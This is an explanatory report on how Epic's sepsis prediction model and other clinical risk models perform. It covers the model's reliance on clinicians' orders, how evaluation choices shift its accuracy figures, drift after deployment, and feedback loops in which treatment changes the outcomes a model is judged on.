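Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a form of logistic regression that Epic developed on pooled data from three unnamed health care organisations. It ran on electronic health records, not on claims alone, and its inputs covered demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures. Several times an hour it gave every patient a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital used 6.

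Some of these inputs were care-process variables. The most troublesome was whether the patient had received antibiotics, because a doctor who starts them usually already suspects an infection.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used administrative data to label its model's cases, counting a stay as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis. It set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that the model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or billed would count as not having it, and the German chart review by Schwarzkopf and colleagues suggests that there may be many such patients.

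A hypothetical case shows how such a model can seem more useful than it is. A woman on a ward becomes confused at noon. At 1 pm a doctor orders a lactate test and blood cultures, and at 1:30 she starts antibiotics. The record of the antibiotics pushes the model's score over the alert threshold at 1:45. At 2:30 lab results show that her kidneys are failing, and she now meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation would credit the model with warning of sepsis 45 minutes in advance, even though the alert came 45 minutes after the doctor's first order.

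### The first Michigan test

Andrew Wong, Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and 7% of the stays involved sepsis. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code along with signs of inflammation and organ failure.

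The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic's information sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value was 12%. The model raised an alert for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, about 7% of all patients with sepsis. In a response reported by TechTarget, Epic pointed to these patients, whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Singh said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. The two sides had used different definitions of sepsis and of when it starts.

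### Stopping the clock at the first order

Kamran, Singh and others studied a larger set of records from the same hospital, covering 77,582 stays between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of them. They wanted to know how well the model did before clinicians suspected sepsis. Records don't show exactly when suspicion begins, so they used a *recognition marker*, the first recorded sign that clinicians suspected the condition. Here it was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture.

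In 84.8% of sepsis stays, doctors had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. A lactate test was the most common first order (47.1%), followed by antibiotics (23.7%) and blood cultures (20.0%). A US quality measure that rewards early treatment may be one reason for these early orders.

For each stay, the researchers took the highest score before a given cut-off and compared patients who developed sepsis with those who didn't.

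| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. In pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the patient with sepsis got the higher score only 47% of the time. About 5% of patients with an early alert went on to have sepsis (the positive predictive value), which was about the same as the rate among all patients, so early alerts didn't help nurses identify who would develop it.

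The figure probably fell below 0.5 partly because the scoring method used each patient's highest score, and even a meaningless score tends to reach a higher peak over a longer stay. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, while half of the patients without it stayed for more than 86 hours. With a new score every 20 minutes, a patient with early sepsis could contribute the highest of 15 or fewer scores, and a patient who never had sepsis or a suspicious order could contribute the highest of more than 250. The figure therefore does not mean that a low score was a sign of danger.

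Accuracy also depended on the type of order. It hardly changed when the researchers stopped at the order for fluids (0.61), but it fell to 0.53 when they stopped at the blood culture. Stopping at the first diagnostic order, whether lactate or culture, gave 0.49, and stopping at the first treatment order gave 0.55. Kamran and colleagues suggest that doctors order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, and that the model's accuracy benefited from that judgement. If so, removing antibiotics from the inputs would not have been enough to eliminate this benefit. But diagnostic orders also tend to come earlier than treatment, so predicting sepsis before them is harder for any model.

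### How much of the failure came from the orders?

An earlier cut-off leaves the model with less information, so the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 does not reflect only the accuracy that came from doctors, though it is often read that way. The median patient with sepsis had 79 laboratory and drug orders on record when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the time of the first suspicious order.

To address this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders.

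| | Before sepsis criteria were met | Before the first order | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Comparison model without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The comparison model never used clinicians' orders, so losing access to them can't explain its 0.09 drop in accuracy. That drop is a rough estimate of the effect of using earlier data and of the scoring method, which leaves about 0.06 of Epic's drop to attribute to dependence on clinicians' orders. The 0.06 estimate could be too low because the comparison model used nurses' scores, which nurses may fill in differently when they are worried. It could also be too high because the two models differ in other ways.

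In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that the difference between two such AUROCs cannot directly measure the contribution of clinical judgement, because an earlier cut-off changes the distribution of patients and scores and how common the outcome is. They still recommend the cut-off for its original purpose of measuring how well a model performs at the stage when a hospital wants to use it.

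Within Michigan's data, the timing of the scores made the largest difference to the model's AUROC. The AUROC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge included, and 0.62 without the scores from after the patient met the sepsis criteria. Patients who have met the criteria may already have falling blood pressure and failing organs, and a model can detect sepsis from these signs even without treatment data. The 0.87 therefore describes how well the model detects sepsis that has already set in.

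The definition of sepsis probably explains much of the gap between Epic's figures and the 2021 result. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Cull and others identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the first version, at the top of Epic's range. One would expect this of a model trained on billed sepsis and tested on coded sepsis. The patients and hospital also differed, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

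The model's performance also varied with hospitals' mix of patients. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2023) compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and 2022. The first version did worse in hospitals with higher rates of sepsis, cancer or multiple illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patients with cancer or organ disease often have abnormal blood results and take antibiotics for reasons other than sepsis, which may make sepsis harder to detect. Michigan's hospital is a referral centre with many such patients, so the model may do worse there than in an ordinary community hospital.

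Treatment orders therefore seem to explain part of the gap between what Epic reported and what Michigan observed, but less of it than timing, the definition of sepsis and differences in the patients. For a ward deciding whether to switch on the alerts, the cause matters less than the result in Michigan, where the score couldn't separate patients with sepsis from those without it before doctors acted.

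### Epic's reply, and the evidence from hospitals that used the alerts

Epic disputed the 2021 study, telling MedCity News (2021) that the researchers had left out the analysis and tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. It also said that hospital administrators could see the full formula, and cited work from the University of Colorado's health system in which the model was more accurate than the hospital's existing warning score. In Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), two of the company's clinicians compare the model with older screening rules, which flagged patients in labour, and argue that the procedures around an alert matter as much as the mathematics.

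Hospitals could not have fixed the early scores by tuning the threshold locally. A threshold only sets the cutoff in a ranking, and an AUROC of 0.47 means that the ranking was no better than chance. The threshold does affect how late an alert arrives, however. In a 2023 study reported by EHRIntelligence, clinicians had first acted on a possible infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached thresholds of 8 to 10. Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, that most customers use lower thresholds. Lower thresholds do give earlier alerts, but they also produce more false alarms.

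The better argument for the model comes from a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. Emergency patients received either standard sepsis care or the same care with early warning alerts sent to doctors and pharmacists. MetroHealth reports that patients whose alerts were visible got antibiotics significantly faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Yasir Tarabichi, who worked on the trial, said other studies had tested the score in isolation, which isn't how hospitals would use it.

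This result and Michigan's can both be right. An alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion may still help if it prompts a pharmacist to prepare the drug, just as CONCERN passed nurses' worries on to the rest of the team. The MetroHealth trial also took place in an emergency department. It tested the alert and the pharmacist's involvement together, so it doesn't show how much the prediction contributed.

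Other evidence on patients' outcomes is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others that found no improvement in time to antibiotics when a hospital used the model. Cull and others reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after their hospital introduced alerts. But Dutta and colleagues point out that this comparison identified patients by billing codes, and that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate by itself.

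### The second version

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. It made three main changes. It replaced the regression with a large set of decision trees, let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients, and replaced the billing-based label with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Epic says Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review).

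When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records, they count a patient as having sepsis if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics within a set time of each other, and the patient's organ failure score rose by at least two points. The label still depends on clinicians' decisions to order cultures and give antibiotics, although it no longer depends on hospital billing.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version in 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each retrained it locally. They write that the new version addressed earlier concerns, including the use of antibiotics as inputs. Dutta and colleagues list drugs given, procedures and nurses' assessments among its inputs, so it is not a purely physiological model.

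Wong and colleagues repeated the Michigan check but moved the cut-off forward to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if there was one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC before sepsis criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
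| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The early cut-off lowered AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers ran the first version on the same patients, and it did worse at every site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met sepsis criteria. This is the strongest evidence that the new version is better, because both were tested on the same patients with the same definition.

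Comparing the new 0.80 to 0.90 with the old 0.47 is less informative, because the 2026 study included everyone who visited the emergency department, many of whom went home within hours. Ranking a patient with a sprained ankle below one with pneumonia is easy, and it raises a model's score. The first version scored up to 0.84 in these data, compared with 0.62 among Michigan inpatients, which suggests how much the choice of patients and the definition of sepsis can add.

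The results also look better than a hospital's experience would be because the last row of the table omits some sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed almost a third of the cases, and those patients would have had no usable warning.

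The four health systems were already using the model's alerts. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders can help a patient qualify as a sepsis case, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues think this probably had little effect, because recorded sepsis did not become more common after the switch to the new version.

### A test with the alerts hidden

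Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by hiding the scores from staff. They retrained the second version on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in and around Boston, and tested it on 198,494 later encounters in 2024. They applied three definitions of sepsis to the same patients.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
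|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The positive predictive values come from a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms. For Sepsis-3, this threshold flagged about a fifth of all encounters and gave a median warning of 3.4 hours. A hospital could report an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94 for the same model and patients, depending on the definition of sepsis it chose.

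The mix of patients made as large a difference. Emergency visits that ended without admission made up 68% of the encounters. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the group for whom a doctor is most likely to want help, AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

Dutta and colleagues also applied the Michigan cut-off and concluded that accuracy did not significantly degrade before clinicians recognised sepsis. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. For Sepsis-3, they dated the start of sepsis from the first qualifying culture or antibiotic. The main analysis therefore already used only scores from before those events, so stopping at the order for a culture or antibiotic could hardly change the result. The first lactate order is a fairer marker because their Sepsis-3 starting time does not depend on it. When they stopped there, AUROC fell from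 0.89 to 0.75.

Even that drop is hard to interpret, because AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. AUPRC tends to increase when the outcome is more common, so the cut-off may have left a group in which sepsis was more common and patients were harder to rank. Wong and colleagues found almost no drop at the lactate order in any of their four health systems. The two research teams may have handled patients without a lactate order differently in their analyses. Until someone applies one procedure to both datasets, it is reasonable to believe that the second version has some ability to predict sepsis before doctors act, but not that it reaches 0.90 among patients sick enough to be admitted.

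### Counting every alert

All these AUROCs use a single score for a patient's whole stay, but staff have to respond to alerts as they arrive. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluation by stay with evaluation by individual prediction in 31,951 stays at three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The hospitals ran the second version of the model silently and without retraining it.

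The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one when researchers evaluated it by hospital stay. When they checked at each hour of a stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual evaluation method makes the model look more accurate than it is. For patients with sepsis, the method takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay. At Tufts, the median stay without sepsis lasted only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Michigan's inpatients stayed much longer, so the same kind of comparison probably made the model look worse there. Readers can't apply either result to another hospital without knowing how long its patients stay.

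Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual scores, which performed better, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Local retraining may explain part of the difference. But staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts by muting new ones for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend strategies like this, and in their simulation an eight-hour pause substantially reduced the total. At Tufts, the same pause lowered the hourly AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. The researchers think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come just before sepsis began.

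### Cases that no evaluation counts

Every definition of sepsis in these tests relies at least partly on the care patients received or the codes hospitals recorded. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out anyone with sepsis who never got cultures and antibiotics. Those are the patients an independent warning could help most. If the model correctly flagged one of them, the evaluation would count the alert as a false alarm.

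The recorded start of sepsis is uncertain too. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (2025) describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read case descriptions and judged when to treat. As the title indicates, their answers did not match the onset times assigned by Sepsis-3. A model's alert can therefore come several hours before the Sepsis-3 time but after clinicians would have started treatment. Having doctors review charts without seeing the model's scores or the treatment orders would give a better reference, but it is slow and expensive.

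Neither Wong's group nor Dutta's measured whether the second version of the model saves lives. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

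## Why does performance change after a model goes into use?

A model's accuracy can change during use even if its formula stays the same. Staff may change how they test patients, assign codes or record information, so that the same patient produces different data. Doctors may also act on the model's predictions, and their treatment then changes the outcomes used to judge it. These causes can look alike in a monitoring report. Retraining on recent records often helps when recording has changed, but it can do harm when treatment prompted by the model has changed the outcomes in those records.

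### New codes for the same diseases

In October 2015 the United States moved from the ninth revision of the ICD to the tenth, and the number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,600 to 71,500. Few models use so many codes directly, and developers usually run software that sorts them into broader categories first. In *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) used insurance claims for more than 18 million people to check whether these categories stayed stable. In two of the three sorting systems, about one category in six grew or shrank by at least 20% as soon as the codes changed. The table gives examples from the system that the US health department uses to distribute money among health plans.

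| Category | Immediate change in the share of people with a code |
|---|---|
| Heart attack | +131.5% |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | +92.4% |
| Diabetes without complications | −19.1% |
| Completed pregnancy with complications | −54.5% |

Recorded heart attacks doubled that month because the system had begun to include a common type that lacks the classic sign on an electrocardiogram. A rival system that had always included this type showed no meaningful change. New diabetes codes combined the disease with problems such as low blood sugar, which doctors had previously coded separately, so more patients fell into the complications category.

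A model trained on older claims would now apply its heart attack weight to more than twice as many people, many of whom would once have fallen into another category. Ellis and colleagues did not test this with a prediction model.

New payment rules can have a similar effect. When Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the recorded death rate fell (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and others, *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*).

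The supplement also warns about order sets, which are bundles of tests ordered together. Suppose doctors order a lactate test for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 20 of those 100 have sepsis, compared with 9 of the other 900. A model that relies on whether the test was ordered predicts a risk of 20% for tested patients and 1% for the rest. If the hospital then adds lactate to the standard bundle for every admission, the model predicts 20% for everybody. Its predictions for the next 1,000 patients add up to 200 cases, but there would be only 29 if the sepsis rate stayed the same.

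### A change of record system

Researchers often can't see this kind of drift because public datasets hide the dates of care. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the true years of 21,877 intensive care stays in electronic health records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, covering 2001 to 2012. They used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care, and retrained their models every year on data from all earlier years.

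In 2008 the hospital replaced its record software, and each measurement got a new identifier. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. Item 211 was then blank for every new patient, so a model that had learned to use it no longer received heart rates, although nurses were still measuring them.

Nestor and colleagues compared models that used the 181 raw items with models that used 68 clinical concepts. Experts had defined these concepts by hand, for example by combining the old and new heart rate items and merging three kinds of glucose test.

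| Model | Largest fall in AUROC, raw items | Largest fall, clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network that models missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping recovered most of the loss for three of the four models. It also reduced the random forest's largest fall in predicting stays of more than three days from 0.10 to 0.03. Annual retraining on raw items did not quickly restore the models' performance, probably because records from the old system still dominated the training data. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years.

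A test that ignored dates would have hidden much of the problem. With raw items, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 when the researchers split the data from all years at random, but it averaged 0.76 when they tested it on each new year. With clinical concepts, the AUROC was 0.86 on the random split and averaged 0.85 on new years.

The concepts work only for this database, so another hospital would need its own experts to define them. They also account for changes in names but not changes in practice, such as a new order set.

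### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of Covid-19

A pandemic changes patients and care at the same time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model before and after each hospital's first Covid-19 case.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
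| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This alone could have raised the share with an alert. If none of the absent patients would have triggered one, the share would have been 14%, from the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients. The rest of the rise came from a 43% increase in the number of alerts, even though hospitals had a third fewer patients.

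The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained there were too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson and seven others, including the chair of the hospital committee that made the decision, call the alerts spurious and explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

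That explanation is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it because the study of 24 hospitals did not measure accuracy. More than a quarter of Covid-19 patients in hospital during the first wave died or went to intensive care, so an alert could have been right that a patient was deteriorating. It could still have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial infection. If nurses no longer had time to respond, switching the alerts off was reasonable whether or not they were accurate.

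### Good rankings with the wrong risks

Slow changes in care usually affect calibration before they affect ranking. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) tested seven models, built from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, over the next nine years. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75, but all increasingly overestimated risk. Over the period, the share of patients who developed a kidney injury in hospital fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The random forest and the neural network overestimated less than the regression models did.

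*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives a more extreme example, from 317,292 heart operations in Britain and Ireland. EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, gave an average risk of 5.6% in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died. In 2011 it gave 7.6%, when 2.8% died. Patients' recorded risk rose while their survival improved, so the predicted death rate went from about 1.4 times the actual rate to 2.7 times.

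The remedy depends on the kind of drift. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a 2026 study of a Polish intensive care registry, distinguishes *level drift* from *structural drift*. In level drift, the overall risk changes but the predictors keep their relative weights, so a developer can correct the model's baseline. In structural drift, the weights change and the developer must re-estimate the model. In the Polish data, 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death changed significantly between 2010 and 2020, but the fitted model showed only level drift because the changes partly cancelled out. A change in one predictor is therefore weak evidence that the whole model needs rebuilding.

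Even modest drift leads to more errors on the ward. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates how many for a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and used on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in its original period.

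Average performance can also hide differences between groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed 1.74 million operations in the US veterans' health system, using administrative claims and clinical data. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and checked them every quarter until 2023. An automatic procedure adjusted a model whenever its overall calibration worsened. Six adjustments to the readmission model restored its accuracy and calibration, but the model then identified a smaller share of readmissions than it had originally.

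The pneumonia model became less accurate for everyone, but its accuracy fell more for Black patients than for white patients. Updating the model helped both groups but did not close the new gap. Before the updates, its calibration had also worsened for men but not for women, which narrowed the gap between the sexes. The updates then improved predictions more for men than for women, so that gap was wider in later years than it would have been without the updates. About 91% of the patients were men, so a procedure based only on overall performance will mostly respond to changes in the model's performance for men.

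### When treatment prevents the predicted event

A model can appear less accurate after it goes into use because doctors act on its warnings and prevent some of the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Under usual care, 40 of the flagged patients and 18 of the other 900 would have a serious complication. The hospital then starts showing doctors the flags, and they give the flagged patients a treatment that prevents half of their complications.

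| | Flags hidden | Flags shown and acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Complications among 900 others | 18 | 18 |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 53% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The model was right about the risk without treatment, and 20 patients avoided a complication, but every accuracy measure in the table got worse. A model that had stopped working could produce the same figures. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term *self-negating* for a feedback loop in which people's response to a prediction prevents the predicted outcome. In a *self-fulfilling* loop, their response helps bring that outcome about.

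### When a harmful model looks accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital wants to spare some dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model of six-month survival and gives radiotherapy only to those expected to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit most.

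Invented figures show what happens to the model's score. Take 100 patients with each kind of tumour, all of whom used to have radiotherapy.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model appears more accurate because their deaths match its predictions. The setting is plausible because, as Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out, doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer specifically to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. The same could happen to a group that has historically received poor care. An accurate model would predict poor outcomes for them, and doctors short of beds or ventilators might then give them even less care.

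The researchers prove that such cases exist under simple conditions. A hospital that previously treated everyone or no one introduces a model that divides patients into two types, and afterwards treats only one type. The meaning of any change in AUROC then depends on the old policy and on which patients the model selects for treatment.

| Patients the model selects for treatment | Previous policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
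|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good chance of a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good chance of a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The complication example belongs in the first row and the radiotherapy example in the last. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and patients, coding and staff change at the same time, so this table alone is not enough to judge a model. It does show that a model with a stable or rising AUROC can still be unsafe.

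A second proof shows that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital uses it to choose treatments, then either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the outcome. For a model meant to improve treatment, unchanged calibration is a sign that it isn't achieving anything. This doesn't apply to a model used only to forecast budgets, because nobody uses its predictions to treat patients.

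### Retraining on records the model has changed

The usual response to falling accuracy is to retrain on recent data. In the complication example, the new data would show a 20% risk in the flagged group. If the hospital treats patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, the retrained model would stop flagging this group, doctors would stop giving the treatment, and the 40 complications would return. Correcting only the baseline would also mislead, because it would lower the predicted risk for the other 900 patients, whose risk never changed.

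In the radiotherapy example, retraining would entrench the error. The model would then predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours instead of 40%, giving doctors a stronger reason to withhold treatment. The new records would contain no treated patients with such tumours, so nobody could learn from them that radiotherapy had worked.

False alarms can also become recorded cases. For example, a sepsis alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) cites work by Adam and others showing that a model's false positive rate rises when people rely too heavily on its predictions and the model is later trained on the results.

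Akhil Vaid and others simulated the problem with data on 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three situations:

- A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining on records that its own use had changed.
- A new model of death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when a model of kidney injury was already in use.
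- When hospitals used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The kidney model can affect predictions of death because preventing a kidney injury may also save the patient's life. The records then show someone who had all the warning signs but survived. A new model trained on many such records will be worse at telling survivors from patients who die. According to HealthDay (2023), no method of updating models preserved performance in every case.

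These losses come from a simulation, and their size in a real hospital would depend on how often doctors follow the predictions and how well the treatment works. If staff ignore most alerts, the records will hardly change. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients' care the predictions influenced. Without that information, a developer can't tell which records are safe to train on.

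### What an operator can see

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, lists signs that hospitals should monitor, including these.

| Sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Alert volume | A sudden change in patients or inputs, within days | Whether the additional alerts are correct |
| Missing or unusual inputs | A renamed item, a new coding system or a new testing routine | A change in treatment that leaves the inputs alone |
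| Calibration at each site | Where predicted and recorded rates have separated | Whether better care, different coding or the model's own success is responsible |
| Differences between groups | A decline that the overall figures conceal | Whether the model or the recorded outcome is wrong for that group |
| How often staff override alerts | Whether predictions are likely to be changing care | Whether staff are right to override them |

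Alert volume and input data are available immediately. Calibration takes longer to check because the outcomes must first occur and enter the record. A small group at one site may have too few outcomes to distinguish drift from chance.

The timing and location of a change offer some clues to its cause. If inputs change at every site on the day of a software update, the way data are recorded has probably changed. If inputs stay the same but complications fall among flagged patients, and only at sites where doctors can see the flags, the model is probably changing care. In the complication example, the rate among the other 900 patients stayed at 2%, but a general improvement in care or a stricter coding rule would probably have lowered it too. These clues are not proof, since a hospital might introduce a new drug for high-risk patients in the same month as the model.

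Comparing flagged with unflagged patients doesn't settle the matter either, because the model chose them for being different. Gower-Winter and Krempl therefore propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, their estimate of the minimum number of people in each group is

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

where s is the sum of the two groups' event rates and d is the difference between them. For rates of 40% and 20%, N is about 40. For rates of 2% and 1%, it is about 1,135. These are bare minimums that give only about an even chance of detecting the effect, and roughly twice as many people would be needed for an 80% chance. The formula also assumes that predictions affect everyone equally.

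Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which some randomly chosen clinicians have access to the model and others don't. The difference in outcomes between the two groups' patients shows whether using the model helps, regardless of any change in its AUROC. Showing doctors random predictions about real patients instead would be hard to justify.

Monitoring predictive performance can't reveal a harmful self-fulfilling model, but van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the FDA's guiding principles focused mainly on predictive performance. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, reports that US and European regulators encourage monitoring without specifying how to detect drift, and that many health systems lack the staff and equipment to monitor models routinely.

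## How can a dependence on care-process variables be detected before use?

Developers can look for a dependence on care-process variables by running tests on past records before a hospital uses the model on patients, whereas monitoring reveals a problem only afterwards. None of these tests is conclusive, and some give false reassurance when used alone.

### Trace each input to its source

The easiest check, which doesn't need a model, is for the developer to list every input and find out when staff could first see it and why it exists. Yang and colleagues advise recording separately when staff took a measurement, when the result was ready and when it became visible, since these times can be hours apart. The table applies this check to a hypothetical model meant to warn of sepsis before doctors suspect it.

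| Input | When staff can see it | Why it exists | Available before suspicion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine morning blood count | When the laboratory reports it | Ward routine | Yes |
| Extra blood pressure reading at 3 am | When the nurse enters it | Possibly a nurse's worry | Not reliably |
| Unplanned lactate order | At once | Usually a doctor's suspicion | No |
| Sepsis discharge code | After discharge | Billing | No |

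A filter that deletes everything dated after the prediction would remove only the discharge code.

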